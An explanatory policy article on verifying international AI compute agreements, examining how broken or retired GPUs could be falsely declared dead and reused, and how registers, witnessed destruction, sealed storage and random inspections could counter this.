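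The scope for such claims grows with time. Five years after supply stops, a stock that began at one million chips would be 327,000 chips larger at a loss rate of 1% a year than at 9%. Inspectors who don't know the true rate have little basis for disputing a figure in between. No agreement of this kind exists yet, but researchers have drafted rules for one.

### What it takes to restart old chips

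Older chips use more electricity for the same work. To match the peak 8-bit speed of 100,000 H100s, a state would need about 317,000 A100s. At 400 watts each, these would draw 127 megawatts, about 1.8 times the H100s' 70 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment add to both figures.

This comparison overstates the A100's performance in training. The H100 can train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the A100's 8-bit mode handles only integers, so developers normally train on it with 16-bit numbers, which it processes at half the speed. To match 100,000 H100s training in 8 bits, the state would need about 634,000 A100s and 254 megawatts.

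The chips also need matching servers. At eight chips per server, 317,000 A100s fill almost 40,000 servers, while 100,000 H100s fill 12,500. A state that stored complete racks would already have the servers, but one that kept only the modules would need to find old boards, because A100 modules don't fit boards made for H100s. Training also requires fast network links between the servers. At the interruption rate derived from Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs, a job on 317,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 16 minutes, and worn chips might make interruptions more frequent.

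Spare parts run out once a manufacturer moves on to newer products, as Oak Ridge found when Titan's GPUs began to fail. Parts then come mainly from other old accelerators, so some of the retired stock would be used to keep the rest running.

Software is a smaller obstacle. Version 13 of CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, dropped support for the V100's generation in 2025. CUDA still supports the A100, and V100s still run on older versions. A state with good engineers could maintain the old software itself, though it would have to adapt newer programs to it.

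Some states don't have enough old chips for a cluster of this size. About 185,000 of the A100s legally imported into China probably still work, but together they have only as much computing power as about 58,000 H100s.

### When old chips would matter

Retired accelerators would be most useful for work that splits into small, independent jobs, such as running trained models for users, where the A100 can still be the cheapest choice.

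Retired chips returned to service would matter least in a race to train the largest models. About 40,000 B200s match the peak speed of 317,000 A100s and draw roughly a third of the power. A state that can obtain that many B200s has little reason to risk a scandal by secretly reusing old chips.

That changes if an agreement sets a low limit on training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the scale of some leading open models of 2025. If 1,000 A100s ran at half their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach that limit in about 74 days:

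10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 6.4 million seconds

The draft would also restrict sales of new chips and allow limits on their production. Under such rules, a few thousand forgotten A100s could be the easiest way to carry out a banned training run.

### What the proposals provide for dead chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, has the most explicit rule. Broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips count as working chips until an international technical body certifies their destruction. No state may destroy chips without supervision, and owners may not salvage or resell components from this hardware without the technical body's permission. The draft leaves the method of destruction to an unwritten annex.

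Other parts of the draft support this rule. Each state must register all its larger clusters within 120 days, listing the location and type of the chips and their serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents are exempt unless their total memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory limit matters for old hardware because 50 A100s would be exempt on speed alone, but 17 of the 80-gigabyte version exceed it.

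The draft also allows limits on chip production that leave room to replace ageing chips. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues assume that an AI chip's life cycle is typically a few years. For a stock of a million chips, a three-year life would justify making 333,000 replacements a year, whereas failures at 1% a year would justify only 10,000. If owners kept their old chips, an allowance based on a three-year life could add more than 300,000 chips to the stock every year. Inspectors would see this growth, because the destruction rule would keep the old chips on the register. Allowing a replacement only when an old chip is destroyed would prevent the growth.

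Baker's 2023 outline would confine data-center chips to a few kinds of declared site and provides for "elimination facilities" that destroy chips no longer in use. Baker warns that a state could divert chips and report that it had melted them. Inspectors would therefore watch the destruction, and surveillance equipment would record it when they are absent. States could instead store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete. The outline has no separate rule for chips that fail in service, so it is unclear whether a dead GPU still counts toward a state's stock until it reaches an elimination facility.

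*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has no rule for broken or retired chips in its main text. It does suggest retrofitting or phasing out "legacy hardware", meaning chips already in circulation that lack built-in monitoring features. A phase-out would leave many working chips that somebody would have to store or destroy.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips throughout their life cycle, starting at the factory, with a register of owners and locations, random inspections and cameras. They prefer this to searching for secret data centers because lost or stolen chips are hard to find. By the same reasoning, keeping a supposedly dead chip on the register is better than looking for it later.

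Chip retirement gets little attention in this field. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals into categories, from satellite surveillance to production caps. None of the categories deals specifically with broken or retired chips.

### How well would the checks work?

Inspectors first need to identify each chip. In the inspection described by Shavit (2023) in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, inspectors compare the chip's serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, with that of the chip they requested. A match also shows that the owner hasn't secretly sold the chip. The inspectors then look for signs of tampering.

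Labels on the outside are weaker evidence. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that men linked to Supermicro used non-working copies of servers to deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites this case and recommends that inspectors check that the equipment runs. Inspectors could check serial numbers first, then use attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

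A dead chip can't do that, so the strongest identity check is unavailable for the chips that matter most here. Inspectors would have to rely on physical markings, perhaps with help from the manufacturer. They also can't easily confirm that a chip is permanently dead by watching it fail to start, since many faulty GPUs work again after a reset or repair. Destruction is much easier to verify than permanent failure, which is a good argument for counting broken chips as working until someone destroys them.

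#### Sealed storage

Storage suits chips that still work, because the owner keeps something of value. At $7,000 each, a low price for an 80-gigabyte A100 in 2026, 100,000 stored chips are worth $700 million. Wasil and colleagues point to the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses on nuclear material. Inspectors could count the chips once, seal the containers and then mainly check the seals. Remote methods don't help with stored chips, because a chip must be on and connected for a location check to measure how quickly it responds to a signal.

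However, stored chips remain available to a government that leaves the agreement. They may also take longer to become obsolete than Baker expected in 2023. Customers in China can still rent V100s about ten years after the design came out, and chips in storage hardly wear. If an agreement also halts the production of better chips, the old ones may never become obsolete.

#### Destruction and surrender

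Witnessed destruction is the strongest check because nobody can reverse it. Technicians can remove GPUs from a server and processors from a board, so inspectors have to see the processor package and its memory shredded, after someone has recorded the package's identity.

Under the draft treaty, a state has to present a failed chip before it gets credit for the loss. This largely removes the need to argue about failure rates. A state that claims 25,000 failed chips must present 25,000 chips, and it loses all of them even if 20,000 still work.

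The destruction rule has no provision for chips lost to fire or theft, when there may be nothing to hand over. An agreement could keep them on the register as missing, which would be harsh on owners who really lost chips but would give nobody a reason to report false losses. Repair shops in China keep accelerators running partly with components from dead ones, so a ban on unauthorized salvage without exceptions would make more chips fail permanently and increase the number of honest loss claims.

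#### Comparing declared losses

Inspectors could also compare a state's declared losses with those of similar fleets. For 100,000 H100s in their first four years, the central estimate is about 1,000 permanent losses a year, with a range of 300 to 3,000. A claim of 10,000 losses a year would stand out, but a claim of 2,500 might be accurate or might include 1,500 working chips.

Avellar and Grunewald cite Delta's replacement rate of 0.45% a year to show that operators already routinely remove chips from servers. The rate could also serve as a benchmark for loss claims, but it is based on only six replacements. An agreement that required every state to report its chip failures would soon produce much better data.

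A very high claimed failure rate can be true. Faulty resistors in the Titan supercomputer eventually led Oak Ridge to replace about half the machine. Inspectors who received the failed boards could check them for a shared defect, which is another reason to demand the parts. Comparing claimed failure rates is most useful for deciding whom to inspect first.

### What 59 random checks can show

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip in a store, because a random sample from the state's list can reveal gaps. If a share *m* of the listed chips is missing, the probability that *n* random checks find at least one gap is

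1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of the retired chips in a store are missing, inspectors who check one at random have a 95% chance of finding it in place. If they check 59, the chance that all are in place is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so they have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The number of checks needed depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the store, so 59 are enough whether 5,000 chips are missing from 100,000 or 50,000 from a million.

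Smaller gaps take many more checks to detect. The last column of the table shows how long the missing chips would take to reach the draft treaty's training limit if they were all working A100s, networked together and running at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| Share missing | Chips missing from a store of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Time for the missing chips to reach 10²⁴ operations |
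|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 15 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 74 days |
| 0.5% | 500 | 598 | 5 months |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 2 years |

Scher and colleagues would leave a group of 16 H100s unmonitored. They accept that it could reach the limit in about two years, because a run that slow is somewhat impractical. By that standard, inspectors of this store should aim to catch gaps of a few hundred chips, which takes between 600 and 3,000 checks. Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so even 3,000 checks would take three inspectors at most one year.

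If all 59 checks succeed, the inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the store is missing, but that could still be up to 5,000 chips. The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips themselves and that nobody can bring in a missing chip from elsewhere before they look. Baker suggests that sites hold each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on, so that an operator can't always claim that the requested chip has just left.

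Avellar and Grunewald describe a version that requires no visit. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, would name a chip by its serial number, and the owner would have to send it to a nearby American embassy or trade office within perhaps 24 to 48 hours. Stored and broken chips are the easiest to send, since nobody is using them.

### Chips that were never declared

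Random checks of a state's chip register cannot find chips that the state left off it, however many checks are made, because an undeclared chip has no chance of being drawn. Inspectors could locate every chip on a register of 900,000 while another 100,000 sit in an unlisted building.

The IAEA concentrated its nuclear inspections on facilities that states had declared, and it did not discover Iraq's secret weapons program until after the Gulf War of 1991.

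To find undeclared chips, inspectors need an independent estimate of how many there should be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on secure devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, proposes a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. Even good records have gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Records are probably worse for older chips, such as the A100s that China bought.

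Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Old chips are easier to find this way because they use more power for the same amount of computing. A 10-megawatt site filled with A100s would provide only about 5,500 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that if an agreement controls all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when it begins. That holds only if owners can't remove working chips from the register by falsely reporting that they have failed. If they can, the hidden stock can grow every year even if no chips are made or smuggled.

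The rules for dead chips can also be stricter than is useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If a government can easily keep 100,000 chips off its first declaration, it has no need to fake their failure later. Inspectors should therefore put most of their early effort into getting the first count right.

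### Is it worth the trouble?

Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million leading chips failed each year, there would be about 202,000 failed chips to inspect. At 1,000 chips per inspector, checking each one would take about 200 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, and checking them in batches should take fewer still. Baker estimated that inspecting a far larger stock of chips in use would cost the world economy about three times as much in interruptions as nuclear inspections do. Inspecting failed and stored chips interrupts nothing because they aren't in use. The main expense falls on owners who have to destroy surplus chips that still work, which they could avoid if sealed storage were allowed instead.

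Companies may worry more about secrecy. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which chips less sensitive than declarations of what the chips do. Shavit also notes that owners can remove storage drives before sending hardware to a neutral site. But declared losses would reveal how often each chip model fails, which companies rarely publish. Huawei, for instance, might not want customers or rivals to know the failure rate of its Ascend chips. Inspectors could keep the numbers confidential, and owners could destroy failed chips at their own sites with a witness present, so that no foreign laboratory could study the design. Neither measure would fully satisfy a government that distrusts the inspectors.

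Honest mistakes in the records can look like cheating. Technicians swap GPUs between servers, and somebody has to record every move. If a state hides nothing but has the wrong location recorded for 0.5% of its chips, 59 random checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one mismatch, which would condemn the state under a rule that treats any mismatch as cheating.

The remedy is to check more chips before accusing anyone. In 600 checks, the careless state would have about three mismatches, while a state with 5% of its chips missing would have about 30. Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation and closer monitoring, and finally with a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. A clerical error should usually be resolved at the first step, when the owner finds the chip in another rack.

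Old chips are mostly not worth policing for export controls in 2026. New chips add so much capacity each year that a few thousand revived A100s would matter less than the uncertainty about smuggling, and inspectors would do better to look for undeclared B200s. Old chips matter much more under a treaty that freezes supply or sets a low training limit, because they then make up a growing share of the computing capacity a state could use to break it. A register that keeps dead chips on the list until somebody destroys them costs little to start early. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* makes a similar case for registering even fairly small numbers of data-center chips, because it would be much easier to extend oversight to them later if they turned out to be more dangerous than expected.
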